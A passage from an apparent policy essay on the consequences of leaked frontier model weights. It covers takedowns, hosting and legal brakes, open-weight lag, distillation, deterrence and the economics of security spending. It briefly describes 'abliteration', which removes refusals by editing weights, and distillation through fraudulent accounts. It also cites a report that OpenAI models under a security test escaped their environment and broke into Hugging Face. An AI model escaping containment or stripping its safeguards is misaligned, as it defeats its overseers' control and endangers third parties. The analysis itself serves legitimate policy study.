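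This time the notice disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them unrelated to the leak. The repository that Anthropic named belonged to the same network as the company's own public Claude Code repository, which thousands of people had legitimately forked. AI News' *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos trying to yank its leaked* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called the result an accident. Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub then restored the rest, about 99% of the disabled repositories.

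*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) counts 8,100 separate notices, apparently by mistake. GitHub referred to an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", wording that APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* repeats from PCMag. GitHub worded its note on Meta's notice the same way. Bulk removal of this kind is common on GitHub. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports 2,661 notices and 47,228 repositories for 2025, or about 18 repositories per notice, with two months accounting for nearly half of the repositories. A large takedown figure in a headline may therefore reflect a single complaint about a popular project.

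Even the accurate part of the notice achieved little for Anthropic. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, a programming tool from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. Jin put the rewrite on GitHub as "Claw Code". Jenkins reports that it became the fastest-growing repository in the site's history, with 100,000 bookmarks. The project's description, *Claw Code*, says that its author studied the exposed code first, that the rewrite is not yet a complete replacement for the original, and that the project no longer includes the leaked files.

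Anthropic's notice covered direct copies. It is unclear whether a rewrite by an AI tool also infringes, though Jenkins leans towards thinking it does. But Anthropic's position is weakened by the fact that Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, which raises the same doubt about human authorship as model weights do. Claw Code was still online a month after the leak.

### What carries over to a frontier model

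None of these leaks involved a hazardous model. DeCSS and Claude Code were not weights, and hobbyists could store and share all three on ordinary equipment. The leaks are also famous because they spread. If a contractor had shared weights with a dozen friends and the owner had quietly recovered every copy, there would be no appeal court opinion and probably no news story. The three cases therefore cannot show how often leaks become public, but they are much better evidence of what happens afterward, which is the situation the argument's opening premise describes.

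The film industry struggled partly because it responded slowly, sending its first letter 29 days after DeCSS appeared. Anthropic sent its notice after about a day, but by then people had already copied the source code and begun to rewrite it. An owner of leaked frontier weights would probably have somewhat longer to respond, because the files are much bigger. The table shows how long one person would need to download each file at 100 megabits per second. The LLaMA sizes assume two bytes per weight, and the last row uses the one-terabyte model from earlier examples.

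| File | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest printed version of DeCSS | under 1 kilobyte | instant |
| File in the Claude Code release | 59.8 megabytes | 5 seconds |
| Smallest LLaMA model | 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes |
| Largest LLaMA model | 130 gigabytes | 2.9 hours |
| Model with one trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |

The delay before anyone else has a complete copy can be longer than 22 hours. Nobody can finish downloading a torrent until the original uploader has sent out every piece at least once. This could take several days on a slow home connection, but it takes only a couple of hours if the thief rents a fast server. An owner who finds the uploader before the upload finishes could still prevent the leak from spreading.

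So size gives the owner some time against a careless amateur but very little against anyone else. It does not prevent wide distribution either. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, and many people have downloaded it. Hugging Face hosted that model and would presumably refuse to host a stolen one, but people can share a stolen model by torrent without such a host. Running a model that large, however, takes hardware that would exclude most of the people who ran LLaMA on a gaming card.

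The tricks that kept DeCSS and Claude Code in circulation would be much less useful with weights. A programmer with an AI tool's help can read half a million lines of code and write something that does the same job. Nobody can do this with a trillion numbers whose individual meaning is unknown, and there are far too many to print on a T-shirt. People who want the model need the file itself or a copy derived from it, so leaked weights should be easier to recognise than leaked ideas. But a holder can round the numbers to save space or train the model a little more. Either step changes the file enough that a host looking for an exact match will miss it, while the model works about as well as before.

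People who spread a hazardous model would also have different motives from those who spread DeCSS or LLaMA. Linux users who posted DeCSS believed they were entitled to watch films they had paid for, and many of those who downloaded LLaMA wanted to experiment with it. A model that helps people make biological weapons is unlikely to inspire a comparable protest movement. More hosts would probably comply at once, and the police would take an interest. Norwegian prosecutors tried Johansen at the urging of the film industry, but two courts acquitted him. Someone who broke into a developer's servers and published a hazardous model would be far easier to convict.

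For these reasons a hazardous model might well end up with fewer public copies than DeCSS had. This would help, because many people who might misuse a model on impulse will not spend a week looking for it. The three cases do not show how much it would help, since the figures count pages and repositories, and nobody measured whether downloads fell after the takedowns. A notice can also draw attention to a leak. Under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so a developer that sends one confirms to its readers that the files are genuine.

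However, public reluctance to share a hazardous model would not be enough to recall it, because one person can start a torrent and a few dozen committed people can keep it going.

The more worrying thieves would probably not publish the weights. The appeal court called DeCSS an odd trade-secret case because the usual defendant is a competitor who wants to keep the stolen secret from everyone else. An intelligence service that stole a frontier model would likewise keep its copy secret. There would be nothing online to name in a takedown notice, so the three leaks offer no evidence about thefts of that kind.

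## What can still be slowed once copies circulate

Even if nobody can retrieve every copy of leaked weights once they have spread, as the argument assumes, recall may not be the right test. A copy does harm only if someone finds it, has the computers to run it and is willing to use it, and other people can interfere at each of those points. A stolen model that 50 people can run is a smaller problem than one that 50,000 can run, even though no court could end either leak.

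Five obstacles could still slow people who want to use a leaked model. The table gives rough estimates of how many would-be users each obstacle would stop if a closed model with a trillion weights were on a public torrent. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured this.

| Brake | Who controls it | Businesses stopped | Hobbyists stopped | Criminal groups stopped | States stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
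| Hosting platforms | Sites such as Hugging Face | some | some | few | none |
| Cloud providers | Companies that rent out chips | some | some | some | none |
| Hardware needs | Nobody directly | few | most | some | none |
| Legal risk | Courts and prosecutors | most | some | few | none |
| Export controls | Governments | some | few | few | some |

### Hosting platforms and cloud providers

Many people look for models on Hugging Face. If the site removed a stolen model, anyone who still wanted it would have to search for a torrent and trust its contents.

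The best evidence of how Hugging Face enforces its own rules concerns open-weight models that no longer refuse requests. One common way to make them is "abliteration", in which a programmer finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November, and Stokel-Walker questions how the company is following its own content policy.

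Some of those models are surely too small to help an attacker much. But their uploaders had labelled them, so the company could have found them with a search, and it evidently did not treat them as urgent. It would have stronger reasons to act against stolen weights, because the owner would complain and might sue. Most likely it would quickly remove the copies the owner reported and leave renamed or altered ones up until somebody noticed. A renamed copy would be easy to miss among the site's text-generation models, which Özcan and colleagues put at more than 200,000 in 2025.

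Cloud providers can close a customer's account, but they do not normally inspect what customers run on rented chips. On 31 August 2026 a start-up called Abliteration released a version of GLM-5.3 with its built-in refusals removed. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the company offers the modified version for "offensive cyber" work, among other uses. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight and with the help of American technology.

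Anyone could lawfully download GLM-5.3, so a cloud provider had little reason to turn away a business that wanted to run it. A provider would have a reason to turn away a customer running stolen weights, if someone told it what the customer was running. A criminal group could also rent the chips under a false name or use another company's cloud account after breaking into it.

A seller of this kind also weakens the other limits on the use of a leaked model, because one group with a suitable server can rent it out to thousands of hobbyists who could not run it themselves. But the police can cut off all those customers at once by shutting down the seller, which they cannot do when each customer has the file.

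### The hardware a large model needs

Some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out. A stolen frontier model would probably need the specialised kind. To answer at a useful speed, it has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. For a trillion weights at one byte each, the weights alone require:

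- 42 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, or
- 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each

This stops most hobbyists at home, but not a business, a well-funded criminal group or a state. A hobbyist with a few hundred dollars can also get around it by renting the chips for an evening.

Compression soon reduces the number of chips needed. If the holder rounds each weight to half a byte, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on seven 80-gigabyte chips, one fewer than a standard eight-chip server contains. This rounding usually makes the model slightly worse. Two of the newer 288-gigabyte data-centre chips can hold the same file. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers keep finding ways to run capable models on a wider range of devices with less computing power.

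*Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. These are new, smaller models, and a stolen trillion-weight model may still be too large for a gaming card by then. But hardware requirements limit access only briefly, because after about a year a hobbyist who could not run the stolen model may be able to run a new one that is just as good.

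The thief can also speed this up by training a small model on the stolen model's answers, with no developer monitoring accounts or limiting the number of questions.

### Legal risk and export controls

Legal risk deters businesses most. A company that knowingly uses stolen weights is liable for misappropriation, and it has assets to lose, employees who may report it and customers whose lawyers ask where its software came from. It can also use open-weight models lawfully and for free. Businesses evidently value these models. Lawfare describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models.

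The same risk deters other holders much less. A hobbyist may reasonably expect nobody to sue over one download, a criminal group is already breaking the law, and a foreign state is mostly immune from lawsuits.

Governments can also use export controls, which forbid companies to supply certain goods, software or technology to foreign buyers without a licence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are published, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places where something has to pass through a few people or companies. After a leak, the obvious chokepoints are the sale of advanced chips and their rental to foreign customers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed that it was willing to apply export controls to hosted models as well.

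Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, is much more doubtful and thinks export controls gain time at best. The government can put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it, but Americans can still download that developer's public model. Freely published software mostly falls outside the export rules. A ban on a free model file under the government's emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout discusses models that developers chose to publish, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a file posted by a thief the same way.

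Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, but a White House adviser alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Chip controls are also better at slowing the training of new models than at stopping the use of a stolen one, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, while running one copy takes a single server, which any government can obtain. Controls would matter more if a state wanted to run a hundred thousand copies of the stolen model, for example to search all of a rival's software for weaknesses at once.

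Measures that slow the spread and use of leaked weights may not stop the people most likely to misuse them. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on open weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files. His argument applies even more strongly to stolen weights. Security teams can use a published model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, but they will not use a stolen one, even though criminals will. A leak can therefore do more harm, relative to its benefits, than an open release of the same model. These measures are still useful because hobbyists and small-time criminals also depend on lawful websites and rented chips.

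### How many months a thief gains

Even if these measures stop nobody, the harm a leak adds still depends on how soon people could have obtained an equally good model without a theft.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a common index of test scores to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag had grown by a day each day since. Several other leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

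Other measures of general ability give similar figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete.

The lag has been longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for hazardous models. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. One simulation required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten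 months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests are better for comparing models than for judging what a model could do to a well-guarded bank.

A lag in months also means a difference in ability. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. A thief who stole the best closed model would therefore have a model that could handle hacking tasks about twice as long as the best open model could.

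A thief might gain more than these lags suggest, because all the figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who stole a model three months before its release would gain those three months as well.

The figures also describe the past, but the thief's gain depends on how long open models will take to match the stolen one. Government intervention could change that lag quickly. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that China has not yet decided how to balance open releases against security. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on open-weight models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the lag would grow and a stolen model would be worth more.

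The lag may also differ between dangers. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the hazardous tasks. This is only one evaluation of one model, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons.

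### What the months are worth

A simple estimate combines the brakes with the lag:

added harm = harm per month without brakes × months gained × (1 − share stopped by the brakes)

Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that people would do $100 million of harm a month with a leaked model if nothing slowed them. If the thief gains 6.5 months and the brakes stop 60% of users, the leak adds $100 million × 6.5 × 0.4, or $260 million of harm. With a lag of three months, it adds $120 million. If the thief took the model three months before its release, the gain is 9.5 months and the leak adds $380 million.

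The estimate treats every user as equally harmful, and that can make it badly wrong. Suppose that the $100 million comes from two groups:

- 1,000 hobbyists who each do $10,000 of harm a month, or $10 million together
- 10 criminal groups that each do $9 million of harm a month, or $90 million together

If the brakes stop 900 of the hobbyists and one of the criminal groups, they stop 89% of the users but only 18% of the harm. Estimating the added harm over 6.5 months from the share of users stopped gives about $70 million, while using the share of harm stopped gives $533 million. A brake that works mainly on hobbyists may therefore greatly reduce downloads but do little for victims. If a single intelligence service holds the only copy, the brakes stop almost nothing.

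Sceptics reply that even the larger figure is only the cost of capabilities arriving early. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that restricting access to the strongest cyber models is now pointless because freely available ones have caught up. Stout argues that billions of devices need protection, and that cheap open models might protect them all where a $200-a-month subscription cannot. If both are right, guarding weights closely delays attackers by a few months and may delay some defenders too.

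How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose the developer shares a new model with defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and an open-weight equivalent comes out 6.5 months later. The table shows how long attackers would have a comparable model before defenders fix the weaknesses it can find, with and without a leak on the first day.

| Defenders | Exposure without a leak | Exposure with a leak | Added by the leak |
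|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once, need 5 months | 0 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Start at once, need 10 months | 3.5 months | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| Wait until attackers have the model, then need 10 months | 10 months | 10 months | 0 months |

The sceptics' conclusion follows if defenders wait until they are under attack. In that case, the leak makes the damage happen sooner but does not increase it.

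Mythos suggests that at least some defenders get a head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. They judge that GLM-5.3 ended this head start within about five months of Mythos's announcement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free rival as dangerous and its own restrictions as worthwhile. The figure also counts vulnerabilities that were found, which may not have been fixed.

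Fixing software takes longer than finding its faults, and a published fix can itself help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. A head start therefore helps less than the number of discovered vulnerabilities suggests, because developers also have to get the fixes to users quickly. In October 2026, critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in a rush that some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks that patching has sped up, and reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. Lambert also expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If response teams are already short of time, an extra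 six months would help them a good deal.

Biological weapons are different, because no company can send the public an update that fixes a weakness in the human body. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment can take years, so defenders would achieve less in six months. But each month of access may carry its own small chance of a disaster. If there were a 0.1% chance each month of an attack that killed a million people, 6.5 extra months would add about 6,500 expected deaths. Those months would add only about 5% to a decade of exposure, since the danger continues after open models catch up. For a government deciding whether a security measure is worth its cost, the number of deaths is more useful than the percentage, because the measure cannot reduce the danger during the rest of the decade.

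For most models, then, the sceptics are right that a leak changes little, because those models would do little harm in a few months. But a few months matter for a model that can find serious faults in widely used software, as long as defenders are already at work.

### Distillation as another way out

Through distillation, described earlier, an outsider can get much of what a hosted model can do without breaking into a server, by training a new model on its answers. American agencies accused six China-based firms of this in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet, and the accusation suggests that it already happens on a large scale. In July the White House had said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

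Stout cites Anthropic's earlier disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer might easily reach, so a developer that looks at accounts one at a time may notice nothing. Stout argues that the developer is still best placed to stop such collection, because it can see payments, connections and patterns of questions across all its accounts long before a regulator could.

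If distillation helps open models catch up, part of their lag depends on how well developers police their customers. A law that required developers to secure their weights but not to monitor customer accounts would still leave distillation possible, and securing the weights might lead some would-be thieves to use it more. This weakens the case for spending very large sums to protect the weights of a model that anyone with a credit card can query.

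It does not weaken the case much when the developer has not released the model. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, but someone who breaks in can copy its weights. That thief would also gain the most time, since open-weight developers would not yet have seen any of the model's answers.

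## Whom lawsuits deter and whose losses they pay

Even if a trade-secret lawsuit cannot bring leaked weights back, the threat of one can deter theft, mainly by people with careers or companies to lose. Damages compensate only the owner of the weights, not others the leak hurts.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, modelled offenders as people who weigh what they might gain against what they might lose. In the simplest version, a penalty deters someone if:

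chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the offence

A $5 million penalty deters a theft worth $1 million to the thief only if the thief believes the chance of incurring it is above 20%. The penalty includes everything the thief would lose, such as a career or years of freedom. The thief's estimate of the chance may be far from the real one.

Someone who steals model weights faces a penalty only if someone else notices the theft, identifies the thief, gets them before a court and proves the case. Suppose that for a criminal group abroad the chances of these steps are 50%, 50%, 20% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance of a penalty is then 4%, so the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh a gain of $20 million. Congress could raise the penalty, but that would not make foreign hackers easier to find. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First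 Century*, a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), found much more consistent evidence that a higher chance of arrest deters crime than that a longer sentence does.

The table applies Becker's rule to five kinds of taker. All the figures are invented.

| Taker | Gain | Chance of penalty | Size of penalty | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee hoping for a better job | $1 million | 50% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
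| Commercial rival in the same country | $500 million | 60% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Criminal group abroad | $20 million | 4% | $50 million | $2 million |
| Foreign intelligence service | $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Anonymous person who re-posts the file | $50 | 0.15% | $4,000 | $6 |

On these figures the law deters the employee and the rival but none of the others.

Employees are easy to deter because the employer knows who they are and a conviction would end a well-paid career. The threat has less effect on someone who is angry with the employer or confident that nobody will notice.

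An established rival has even more to lose. It would also have to hide the weights' origin from its own engineers, any of whom might report it, and it can imitate much of a released model through distillation without breaking into anything. Rivals abroad are harder to sue, but a 2022 law allows the US government to impose economic sanctions for trade-secret theft. The government began using these sanctions in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. They can cut a company off from American banks and suppliers even if no court has jurisdiction over it, which matters to a firm that trades internationally.

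A criminal group that already faces prison for hacking and extortion has little reason to worry about a civil claim on top.

Intelligence services are mostly immune from lawsuits, and their officers rarely travel to countries that would arrest them. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking US companies, and none has stood trial. Governments can put pressure on each other instead. Hickey and colleagues describe how the United States, after investigating cyber intrusions and other complaints, raised tariffs on more than $200 billion of Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 American prosecutors were still alleging state-sponsored hacking, this time of vaccine research. The tariffs were a poor test of deterrence, because they were a response to several trade complaints and no agency could have avoided them just by giving up hacking.

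The closest precedent for suing people who re-post files is the record industry's campaign against music sharing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, counted at least 30,000 people whom American record companies had sued or threatened between 2003 and 2008. Most cases settled for a few thousand dollars. If 20 million Americans were sharing music, each had about a 0.15% chance of paying perhaps $4,000, for an average of $6 per person. File sharing continued. Fewer people would share a hazardous model, so each would run a bigger risk. If 30 people kept a torrent going and investigators could identify ten, each would have a 33% chance of being identified. The penalty might include prison, which would deter many casual sharers.

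Careless insiders do not fit the rule, because they never decide to leak anything. Whoever packaged the Claude Code update that exposed its source code in March 2026 had nothing to gain from the mistake. The threat of dismissal may make people more careful, but it also gives them a reason to delay reporting an error, and a report is most useful in the first hours after a leak.

The taker of the weights may also be software that no sanction can deter. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their restricted environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

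### Three insiders

Two recent prosecutions show what happens when the law does catch an employee.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and founded a company in China that planned to train large AI models. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, so they were closer to blueprints than to model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

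Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, five Chinese entities in all, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese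 entities over trade secret theft*.

An engineer tempted to do what Ding did will pay more attention to his sentence than to the ten-year maximum. That sentence was for a theft the judge considered feeble, and someone who took a complete frontier model could expect a harsher one. But Ding kept uploading for a year, which suggests that the risk of getting caught did not look very high to an insider.

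Joshua Schulte received a far heavier punishment, 40 years in prison. Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and fell out with a colleague. In April 2016, shortly after the agency had removed his administrator access and warned him, he used a hidden session to copy its entire archive of tools. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks, which published material from it in 26 batches between March and November 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* puts the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the judge said at sentencing that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage". The sentence also covers other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images, but Fortune (2024) reports that the leak accounted for most of it.

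Schulte had been in jail since 2018, and a jury convicted him of the theft in July 2022. Three months later, researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 caught new malware built from the source code of Hive, one of the stolen CIA tools, according to Cybersecurity Help's *New backdoor based on leaked CIA's Hive spyware spotted in the wild*. The Hacker News' *CIA's Hive Malware* (2023) adds that the attackers had extended Hive with new functions and that nobody had identified them. The code was still available when Tapiador explained it to a university audience in *A Tour of the Hive Implant* (2024).

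Punishing the person who leaked the files did not stop strangers from using them five years after publication. Software like Hive becomes less useful as companies fix the weaknesses it exploits, and Hive's new users had to adapt it. Stolen weights would also become less useful as better models appeared, but they would work immediately.

Schulte's 40-year sentence did not stop Peter Williams, who was in the same line of work, though it might still deter other insiders. A commentary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls the sentence the longest yet for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying. Williams worked for an American defence contractor and stole eight hacking tools between 2022 and 2025, continuing after Schulte was convicted and sentenced. The tools relied on software flaws with no available fix. They went to a Russian broker that says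 it sells to the Russian government, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

Three cases cannot show how well the law deters employees, because the people it deters never appear in court. Thousands of engineers have had access to valuable AI secrets, and very few have faced charges. But a single leak of a hazardous model is enough to do harm. If 1,000 people could each copy the weights and the law deterred 99.9% of them, one would still be willing to try.

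### What the owner can claim

The U.S. Code gives a court several ways to calculate damages for a stolen trade secret:

- **Actual loss:** what the theft cost the owner, such as profits from customers who left.
- **Unjust enrichment:** what the taker gained, as far as the actual loss does not already include it.
- **Reasonable royalty:** what the taker would have paid for a licence. A court can award this instead of the other two.
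- **Exemplary damages:** up to twice the amount above, added on top if the theft was wilful and malicious. The total can therefore be three times the basic award.

Suppose a rival steals a model and sells access to it. The owner loses $200 million in profits. The rival earns $300 million, of which $120 million comes from customers it took from the owner. The owner can claim its $200 million loss plus the remaining $180 million of the rival's profit, or $380 million. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award as much as $760 million more, for a total of up to $1.14 billion.

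Courts do award damages on this scale. In the *Motorola* case described earlier, the appeals court upheld $135.8 million in basic damages under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and $271.6 million in exemplary damages, the maximum allowed.

The largest gain from taking weights is often the training cost avoided, and courts disagree about whether an owner can claim that amount. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), the appeals court in Chicago upheld a $140 million award based on the development work the taker had avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided costs, because the owner's secret had kept its value and an injunction already prevented further use. Under the New York approach, a developer whose weights were on a public torrent would have a better claim to avoided costs than one whose rival had kept the file private,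 because publication destroys the secret's value.

None of these calculations includes harm to third parties. Suppose a criminal group uses a stolen model to break into a hospital, which pays a $5 million ransom and spends another $30 million rebuilding its systems. The hospital has no claim under the Act, because only an owner of the secret can sue. The owner of the weights could argue that the ransom was unjust enrichment and claim the $5 million. Nobody could claim the $30 million under the Act. The hospital could sue the hackers under other laws if it could find them, and whether it could sue the developer is a separate question.

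The EU's Trade Secrets Directive follows the same pattern. A court bases damages on the harm to the secret's holder, including lost profits, and considers the infringer's unfair profits. The directive does not provide for exemplary damages, and it lets member states limit what employees owe their employers for unintentional violations.

Exemplary damages could make up for some of what the basic award leaves out. Economists usually defend them as a way to correct for wrongdoers who escape. If only one taker in three pays, tripling the award makes the average payment equal to the harm. If the chance is 4%, as for the criminal group above, the award would have to be multiplied by 25. Triple damages on an owner's loss of $2 billion come to only $6 billion. That may be a small part of the harm to everyone else, and the owner receives all of it.

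### Thieves who cannot pay

Large awards also work only if the taker can pay them. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $400,000 loses $400,000 whether the judgment is for $1 million or $2 billion, so raising damages beyond what a person owns adds no deterrence. People in this position also have less reason to take care or buy insurance, because the victim bears part of any loss.

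Suppose an engineer has $400,000 in savings, and a buyer offers them $1 million for a copy of the weights. Even if the engineer were certain to lose a lawsuit and all their savings, they would end up $600,000 ahead as long as they could hide the payment.

Courts can also order payment from future income, generally up to a quarter of take-home pay, and American bankruptcy law often does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury. An engineer who takes home $300,000 a year might have to pay $75,000 a year, or $1.5 million over 20 years. That would make the deal a bad one for the engineer but cover less than 0.1% of a $2 billion loss. Collecting even that much would require the engineer to keep a well-paid job after a public judgment for stealing from an employer.

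The law relies mainly on prison to deter people who cannot pay damages, because they can still lose their freedom. The threat of prison can deter an employee when no realistic damages award would, but imprisonment does not compensate anyone.

Most of those who take stolen weights and can pay damages are established companies, which are also the least likely to use the weights for cyberattacks. An owner may therefore recover a good deal of money if a rival obtained the model, but may recover nothing if criminals did.

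### How much security an owner buys

An owner has a strong reason to prevent leaks because damages will not cover some of its losses. But as the opening example showed, an owner that considers only its own finances can still decline a security measure that would benefit society. A simple model shows how large the shortfall can be.

Call the owner's spending on security x, and the chance of a leak at that level of spending p(x). L is what a leak would cost the owner, after subtracting any damages it expects to collect, and H is the external harm. The owner chooses x to make its own total cost as small as possible:

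x + p(x) × L

Society as a whole would want to minimise:

x + p(x) × (L + H)

The owner stops spending on security when another dollar would lower its own expected loss by less than a dollar. That dollar would still lower everyone's combined expected loss by more than a dollar, because the combined loss also includes H. The owner therefore stops too early whenever H is above zero and further spending would still help.

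In a hypothetical case, a $300 million security control cuts the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. A leak would cost the owner $2 billion and other people $50 billion.

- Saving to the owner: 4% × $2 billion = $80 million
- Saving to society: 4% × $52 billion = $2.08 billion

Buying the control would leave society $1.78 billion better off but the owner $220 million worse off, so the owner doesn't buy it.

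Owners can usually choose how much to spend on security. Suppose instead that the chance of a leak falls smoothly with spending x, according to p(x) = 5% ÷ (1 + x/$75 million). This curve also gives 5% with no spending and 1% at $300 million. The best choice for the owner is then to spend about $12 million, which leaves a 4.3% chance of a leak. The best choice for society is about $367 million, roughly thirty times as much, which leaves a 0.85% chance.

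The earlier example of a biological weapon gave about 6,500 expected deaths. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess new rules, so the expected harm would be over $65 billion, which is more than the $50 billion used here for external harm. That estimate depends on an invented chance of an attack. For most models, H would be close to zero, and the owner's choice would be nearly the same as society's.

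The best-known formal result on security spending comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002). For two broad families of curves relating security spending to the probability of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of the loss it expects without extra security. In the example, the owner expects to lose 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, so it should spend at most $37 million, which rules out a $300 million control.

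The 37% limit assumes that the firm is neutral about risk, makes one decision for one period, and faces a fixed loss. It also assumes that each extra dollar of security helps less than the one before, and that attackers do not change their behaviour in response to the firm's security. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other plausible curves relating security spending to the risk of a breach allow the best spending to reach 50% of the expected loss, and to approach 100% under slightly looser assumptions.

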